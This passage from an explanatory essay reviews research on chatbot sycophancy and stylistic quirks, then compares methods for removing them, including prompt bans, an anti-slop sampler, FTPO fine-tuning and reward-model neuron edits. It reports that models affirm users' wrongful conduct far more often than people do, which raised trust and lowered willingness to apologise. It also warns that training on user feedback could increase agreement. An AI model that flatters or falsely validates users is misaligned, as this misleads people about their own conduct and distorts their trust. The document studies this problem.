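The 49% figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models' rate on these posts was 51%. The human rate was zero by design, so a relative increase over it would be undefined. Stanford University (2026) describes the 49% as an average over the two sets,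 and the average of the 48-point and 51-point differences is 49.5.

For general advice, the rates also exclude answers that did not clearly approve or disapprove, leaving only 885 of 3,027 answers for the median model. The comparison therefore shows that, among answers that took a clear position, models approved far more often, but it doesn't show how often they approved overall. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

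Three experiments with 2,405 participants measured the effects on users. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight turns talking to GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares participants who talked to the validating version with those who talked to the critical one, on scales of about seven points.

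| What participants rated | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in the model's capability | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |

Validation made people like and trust the model more and want to use it again. It affected their view of their own conduct more than their view of the model. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had talked to the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

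The experiment had no neutral version. The critical model had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and some participants may have lost trust in it because it was too harsh. The 8–9% difference could therefore include both trust gained through validation and trust lost through condemnation. The researchers say they found neutral replies hard to use because participants often read them as approval.

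Nobody could check who had been right in these private conflicts. The other two experiments are more informative about whether trust was justified, because participants imagined themselves as the author of a Reddit post whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. By that standard the validating reply was the worse advice, yet participants still trusted it more. The forum's verdict is only a rough guide to who was right, and may reflect the norms of its users.

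### Exclamation marks, emoji and sympathy

None of these experiments varied exclamation marks or stock praise alone, so they can't show how either affects a model's perceived competence or sincerity. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) comes closer for emoji, which it varied separately from the chatbot's emotional wording and from its name and picture. But it studied how helpfully people behave towards a chatbot rather than how much they trust it.

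Broader changes in tone have had mixed effects:

- In *Watching AI Think* (2026), the chatbot displayed some of its "thinking" to the user. Emotionally supportive thinking raised the average warmth rating from 4.01 to 4.71 compared with no visible thinking, but the type of thinking had no significant effect on perceived competence.
- In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people trusted chatbots with a pessimistic attitude 0.22 points less than optimistic ones. The effect was small, and trust did not differ significantly across the eight chatbot versions as a whole.
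- In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), people rated an IT support chatbot as more trustworthy and more competent when it was sensitive to their emotions, though it left them in no better mood.

The IT chatbot's advantage may come from responding to the particular user, which a tic by definition doesn't do. Results from Kadambi and colleagues' other 57 participants provide some support for this. Their chatbot varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone is feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.53 points. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but had no significant effect on trust. Users may therefore trust a chatbot more when it says "That error message is confusing because it names the wrong file" than when it says "Oh no, I'm so sorry!", although the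 experiment didn't test those sentences.

In the first of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' Reddit experiments, 804 people read either a validating or a critical reply in a neutral or a warm style. The warm replies used phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". The researchers measured trust in the model's integrity partly by asking whether it was "genuine" and "truthful", so their trust measure is also a rough measure of sincerity.

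The 2025 preprint reports coefficients for this kind of trust of +0.61 for validation, +0.41 for the warm style, and −0.63 for the combination. Compared with a critical reply in a neutral style, estimated trust is therefore 0.61 higher for a validating reply in a neutral style, 0.41 higher for a critical reply in a warm style, and 0.39 higher for a validating reply in a warm style.

| | Neutral style | Warm style |
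|---|---|---|
| Critical reply | 0 | +0.41 |
| Validating reply | +0.61 | +0.39 |

Validation increased trust in the model's integrity when the style was neutral, but made almost no difference when it was warm. Perhaps gushing agreement seems less sincere than plain agreement, while a friendly tone makes criticism seem well meant. But the evidence for this is weak. The published paper reports an estimate of −0.57 for the combination of validation and warmth, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero, and no significant effect of style on any other outcome. Style also didn't change how much the replies influenced people's judgement of the conflict, so a validating reply without stock phrases could be just as misleading.

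### From one conversation to many

In the experiments, participants trusted the model more when it validated them, but many regular users complain about praise. Both can be true, because praise means less to someone who has learned that the model praises everything.

Suppose a new user thinks there is a 50% chance that their business plan is good. They assume that the model praises 60% of good plans and 20% of poor ones. If it praises theirs, the probability that the plan is good rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. After several weeks, the user has seen the model praise nearly everything and now estimates the rates at 95% and 90%. The same praise from the same model then raises the probability only to about 51%, so it is almost no evidence that the plan is good.

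The participants in the validation experiments had little chance to learn this. Those in the live experiment had only one conversation, and many people described the validating model as "objective" or "fair". According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once people notice the sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. Kadambi and colleagues' participants had 18 exchanges, but the chatbot's manner changed after every two, so no habit lasted long enough to become tiresome.

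Complaints show that some people get tired of such habits. A column in the Hindustan Times objects to chatbots that praise people for choosing an appointment slot or a payment method and keep asking whether they need anything else. But as Wu and colleagues point out, complaints can't show how common a reaction is, because nobody knows how many users felt differently and wrote nothing.

Users who find a quirk irritating may still trust the model's facts. A user can skip "Great question!" and rely on the answer that follows, much as the TechRadar reporter kept chatting to a voice whose fillers she disliked. Familiarity could even make a phrase more likeable. But a user might infer from constant praise that the developer trained the model to please, and start to doubt its agreement too. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because praise and false agreement can vary independently.

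Fortune (2026) reports that Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers on the validation study, said flattering responses still affect users who recognise a model as sycophantic. Such users could trust the model less and still become more convinced that they were right. If so, asking regular users whether they trust a model would be a misleading way to measure its influence on them.

To test directly how quirks affect trust, researchers could randomly give regular users one of two versions of a model for several weeks. The versions would be identical except that one adds stock praise and exclamation marks. Some answers, on harmless subjects, would contain known errors. The researchers could track how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, and ask separately how much people liked and trusted the model. If the added style only annoyed people, the group that saw it would rate the model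 lower but accept answers just as often. If it made them trust the model less where they should, they would reject more of the wrong answers. If they rejected more of the right answers too, the style would have made a good model less useful.

### Suspicion of machine-sounding prose

Once readers associate certain habits with AI, they may hold those habits against a text no matter who wrote it. In another experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 801 people read AI-written replies to a Reddit dispute. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and told others, who saw the same replies, that an AI had.

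Believing that a reply came from an AI made readers trust its author less, but the reply was just as persuasive. Readers who believed the author was human rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher, and their trust in the author was 0.56 points higher for capability and 1.09 points higher for integrity.

This could harm people who naturally write in a style that readers now associate with chat models. If a reader wrongly decides from a few em dashes and the word "intricate" that an AI wrote a person's letter, the reader could trust the writer less than if they knew the writer was human. The loss of trust may be larger or smaller than in the experiment, where participants knew the supposed source from the start. A reader who suspects a colleague of presenting AI writing as their own may also think the colleague dishonest.

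Such suspicions can easily be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Suppose a certain word appears in 20% of the processed abstracts and 2% of the rest. If a reader treats the word as proof of AI, the share of accusations that are correct is

0.135 × 0.20 / (0.135 × 0.20 + 0.865 × 0.02) = 61%

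The reader would be wrong about 39% of the time, even though the word is ten times as common in processed text. If models had processed only 3% of texts, the reader would be wrong about 76% of the time.

These errors would affect some writers more than others. Someone who has always used the word would repeatedly attract suspicion, and each new use would seem to confirm it. If labellers in the Global South have passed some of their preferred vocabulary on to chat models, as Juzek and Ward's argument implies, other writers from the same places could plausibly face more suspicion for using the English they grew up with. Juzek and Ward didn't measure this effect.

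A list of suspect words can also go out of date. When models no longer overuse "delve" and "tapestry", as in Roongta and colleagues' tests, those words aren't evidence of AI, and readers who still rely on them are mostly penalising human writing habits.

Readers who correctly suspect that a model was used may still not know who did the thinking, because the same words could appear whether the model wrote the whole text or only corrected its grammar. Wu and colleagues also cite experiments in which rewriting by a model reduced the variation in texts' complexity by 21–50%. Someone who uses a model only to polish their English may therefore sound more like the model and more like others who use it that way.

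## Ways of removing a quirk, and their side effects

Developers can reduce or remove a quirk in several ways, from adding a line to the prompt to changing the reward used in training. Changes made during training last longer, but they cost more and are harder to reverse. Before using any of these methods, developers have to decide how much of the quirk to keep, because most quirks are sometimes appropriate.

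### Setting a target

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compares how often models and people use "not X, but Y" and its close variants. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting what one has just said, often with something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia had three sizes of Claude write short English texts. The table gives occurrences of the construction per 10,000 words.

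| Genre | Human | Claude | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Promotional text | no sample | 26.4 | – |

Claude seems to overuse the figure in speeches and underuse it in informal answers, but neither result would be significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches were by people such as Lincoln and Jefferson, so the age of the speeches may also matter.

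A bigger concern is that the program may have miscounted the figure. Boggia checked an Italian version of it against 206 hand-labelled passages. In model text, 82% of its matches were real corrections, but in human text only 17% were, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English program made errors at the same rates, Claude's true rate would be about 11 times the human rate in speeches and about three-quarters of the human rate in informal answers. Claude's apparent underuse of the figure could therefore be largely a counting error.

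### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction adds a few tokens to each request and works immediately. Boggia asked Claude for Italian texts with and without a line telling it to write affirmatively and avoid several forms of the construction. The line reduced use of the construction by 72% in speeches, 70% in argumentative essays and 48% in promotional text, though the last result could be due to chance. The two larger models stopped using it, while the smallest used it about half as often.

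General instructions to avoid a quirk may not help. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested 20 models on short stories and found that telling them to avoid clichéd names didn't make names less repetitive. Repetition increased slightly in 13 of the models, though the average increase could be due to chance. Giving each model a list of its own 20 most common names did reduce repetition.

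But naming a word can also make a model more likely to use it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. If P₀ is the probability that the model would have given the word without the ban, the chance that it broke the ban was approximately

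P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

The model used the banned word in 5% of responses when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. In 27% of the prompts where the ban failed, the ban had raised the word's probability.

This was an unusually hard test, since the banned word was often the only good answer. A model told to avoid "Great question!" can start with the answer. Still, the result suggests that instructions are least reliable for the strongest habits. Instructions also leave the habit in the model, so it can return wherever the instruction is missing, as with the creature ban in OpenAI's Codex prompt.

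### Bans during sampling

Software that runs a model can block a word by making its first token almost impossible to choose, but this also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning 8,000 patterns this way reduced Gemma 3 12B's writing quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Their Antislop Sampler waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The new probability, before rescaling, is

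p_new = p_old × 10^(−10*s*)

where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. The sampler also discards any token less than a set fraction as likely as the most likely one. In the paper's example, a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. A ban of strength 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, below the cutoff of 10%, so the sampler allows "Tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, "Mural" would become the more likely word, so a ban that is too strong can block a word the user has asked for.

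At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern, and GPT-5 rated the resulting prose slightly higher than the original model's. The sampler also removed every "not X, but Y" from a small Qwen3 model's output. But going back so often cut output per second by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 to 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few applications need such long lists. The sampler also needs the model's token probabilities, which people using an ordinary chat app don't have.

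Boggia tried two alternatives that need only the finished text. Generating six responses and keeping the one with the fewest corrective contrasts reduced their density from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. Having the model rewrite its response reduced the density to zero. The first method generates about six times as much text, and the second needs another pass. But the first method used the same program to choose the response and measure the improvement, so some improvement was almost inevitable. In the labelled Italian passages, the program found only about half of the real corrective contrasts, so the rewritten responses may still contain some.

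Bans can also remove useful text. For example, the ban on "wait" in reasoning traces may remove the word when a model has a real error to correct.

### Fine-tuning on corrected examples

Fine-tuning avoids the delay by changing the model itself. Paech and colleagues developed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which trains the model on the sampler's corrections. If a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model is about to add "Elara", then "Elara" is the rejected token, and plausible alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya" are the preferred ones.

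For each alternative, let Δ be its raw score (logit) minus the rejected token's. FTPO minimises a weighted average of

ln(1 + e^(*m* − Δ))

where *m* is the margin by which the alternative should win. An alternative's weight falls to zero once Δ reaches *m*, so training stops pushing it. Two further terms penalise changes to the scores, lightly for the tokens in the example and more strictly for the rest of the vocabulary.

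The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B. AI judges scored writing quality and long stories. Word variety is relative to the original model's.

| Version | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
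| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Without the rule that stops training at the margin, FTPO removed 98% of the banned patterns, but the writing-quality score fell to 19.6. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its output layer and removed 66% of the patterns. They didn't check the quality scores with human readers.

Boggia also had trouble with DPO. After training on 570 pairs, the model ranked the training examples well but used more corrective contrasts in new texts (68.9 per 10,000 words, up from 60.3). But DPO can work for other habits. Soligo and colleagues removed almost all of Gemma's distressed language with only 280 pairs.

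Supervised fine-tuning worked much better for Boggia. Training Qwen2.5 7B on 797 plainly worded responses reduced its use of the figure from 75.4 to 1.7 times per 10,000 words. The training used LoRA, so Boggia could adjust the effect by multiplying the contribution of the added parameters by a number α. The table shows occurrences per 10,000 words in a second Italian test.

| α | Speeches | Promotional text | Argumentative essays |
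|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full) | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

Boggia estimates the human rate at about 14 for speeches and 12 for arguments, so an α of 0.75 seems right for arguments but too strong for speeches. No single setting suits every genre, and a weak setting increased the rate in promotional text. Each number comes from only 12 texts, and the human rates probably include many ordinary contrasts that the program miscounted as corrections, so a model that matched those rates could still use far more real corrections than people do. Boggia checked only informally whether the fine-tuned model's texts kept their meaning.

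### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove a habit from the training examples before the model learns it. This adds no computation when the model runs, but it takes effect only after another round of training, and the developer has to know which examples are responsible. It is sometimes possible to identify them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced an open model's repeated stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

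Boggia proposes removing or rewriting promotional text in the examples. For instance, "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" could become "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change". The essay doesn't test either method on a model's main training data.

An automatic filter could easily remove harmless sentences. If Boggia's program screened human writing, about five of every six sentences it removed would be ordinary contrasts. A filter can also miss less obvious traces of the quirk, so the experiments on subliminal learning are relevant to OpenAI's removal of creature words.

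### Correcting the reward model

If a reward model gives higher scores to text with exclamation marks, a developer can correct the scores before using them to train a chat model. Shinoda and colleagues do this by altering a small share of the reward model's neurons (individual units in the network), without retraining the model. They address five features: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

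Researchers ran 500 examples through the reward model and measured how strongly each neuron's activation after the last token correlated with each feature, such as the number of exclamation marks. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When scoring new responses, they fixed these neurons at their median values from the 500 examples. A neuron that tracks exclamation marks then has the same value for every response, so it can no longer raise the scores of responses that contain more of them.

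The method altered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085% of those in the larger FsfairX. Most of the neurons linked to the features were in early layers.

The results for exclamation marks were weak. On pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, the correction raised FsfairX's accuracy from 71.13% to 72.16% and left GRM's at 85.57%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 97 pairs, which would mean FsfairX got only one more pair right. The researchers then used the reward models to label preference pairs for DPO. With GRM, the correction reduced the share of pairs in which the preferred response had more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%. With FsfairX, the share rose slightly.

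Correcting the reward models barely changed how often the chat model used exclamation marks. Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.50 per response after training with the original GRM and 0.49 with the corrected one. With FsfairX, the average was 0.24 before the correction and 0.25 after it.

Training with the corrected GRM instead of the original also raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, from 37.5% to 41.9%. But the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which has stylistic biases of its own.

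The method's main weakness is that it selects neurons by correlation. A neuron that tracks exclamation marks may also respond to something useful, such as whether a reply suits the user's mood, and holding its value constant would remove that information too.

### Learning from users' replies

People often tell a chat model what annoyed them, and developers can train on those replies instead of relying on a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model reassess its own response in light of the user's next message. For each token *y* in the response, they calculate

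advantage = log P(*y* | conversation, user's next message) − log P(*y* | conversation)

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the response. Suppose a model opened with "Great" at a probability of 0.30, and the user replied "Please skip the compliments". If the model would give "Great" a probability of only 0.03 after seeing that reply, the advantage is ln(0.03 / 0.30), or −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. This assigns credit much more precisely than one score for the whole response. In the researchers' examples, advantages stayed close to zero when the user simply changed the subject.

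Four models were trained on about 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on every main test, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B also improved at following instructions but got slightly worse on difficult mathematics and programming requests.

For individual tastes, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate one user who disliked emoji, one who disliked filler such as "Good question" and "I hope this helps!", and one who wanted direct answers with little formatting. Qwen3-8B learned these preferences one after another, with 500 exchanges for each. Its responses still satisfied the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones.

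The same Claude model also judged the responses by choosing which of two better suited the user. The researchers don't report how many emoji or stock phrases remained. Real users may give less useful feedback than the simulated ones, who were told to comment on the style of each response. A user who ignores a compliment and asks the next question gives the model nothing to learn from.

### When a quirk returns in another form

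Banning a phrase moves its probability to the alternatives, some of which may be near-synonyms. Suppose a model opens with "Great question" 50% of the time, "Good question" 20%, "Excellent question" 10%, and the answer itself 20%. If a developer bans only "Great question", the others rise to 40%, 20% and 40% respectively, so 60% of answers still open with praise, down from 80%. If the model praises a weak business plan because it overrates the plan, banning "brilliant" may only change the compliment to "very impressive".

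Most tests of bans count only the phrases on the list, so they would miss an increase in other repeated phrases. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* instead measures the chance that any two characters from a model's stories share a name. Before the ban, this chance averaged about 7.3%, with each model's 20 most common names contributing 7.0 points and other names about 0.3. Telling each model to avoid its 20 most common names cut the contribution from those names to 0.2 points, but raised the contribution from other names to 1.4.

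The paper says such lists don't remove the problem. But by its own figures, total repetition fell by more than three-quarters, so new repetition did not replace most of the old.

The list also made names less natural. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appeared in a register of real names fell from 52% to 20%. Gemma 3 27B began to favour "Hemlock". The ban led Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, to name far more of them and use "Zorvath" 78 times. A version of Gemma trained with FTPO also began to favour new names as the banned ones became rarer.

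The paper's own remedy works better because it tracks how often each name is used across stories. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names and suggests five sets of names. A program then discards any set containing a name that accounts for 2% or more of the characters in either the model's ordinary stories or the new ones so far, and picks the model's preferred set from the rest. This lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, and 44% of the names in English stories were still in the register. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly.

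Suppressing one quirk can also encourage another. When Shinoda and colleagues deducted points for length from GRM's scores, the resulting Gemma model wrote responses that were 22% shorter but contained an average of 0.66 exclamation marks, compared with 0.50 without the deduction. The averages are small enough that the difference could be chance. But if a reward model gives higher scores for both length and enthusiasm, penalising length makes enthusiasm a relatively easier way to raise the score.

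### Whether to remove a quirk at all

A complete ban removes an expression even where it is apt. Peng and colleagues found that a substantial share of models' uses of the Mandarin "not X, but Y" were unnecessary, but a ban would also remove contrasts that correct a real misunderstanding. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether a contrast expresses a necessary distinction, which can't be determined by matching text against a list of banned patterns.

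Training a model to write plainly can also give it a habit. At full strength, Boggia's adapter removed all corrective contrasts from argumentative essays, although people use some. If every developer trained its models to give the same short, neutral answers, readers could learn to recognise that style as they did "delve". The people who choose the target style would also impose their own taste. Paech and colleagues warn that their method could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles, and recommend that people review any list of banned phrases before using it.

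Tastes differ, so users could choose a model's style in a setting, or the model could learn it from their replies. That seems reasonable for emoji, because a preference for them does little harm. Praise and agreement are riskier, since people in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments trusted a model more when it told them they were right. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who train models on users' replies, acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from feedback that rewards misleading answers. A model trained this way could therefore drop the compliments a user finds irritating but learn to agree with that user more often.
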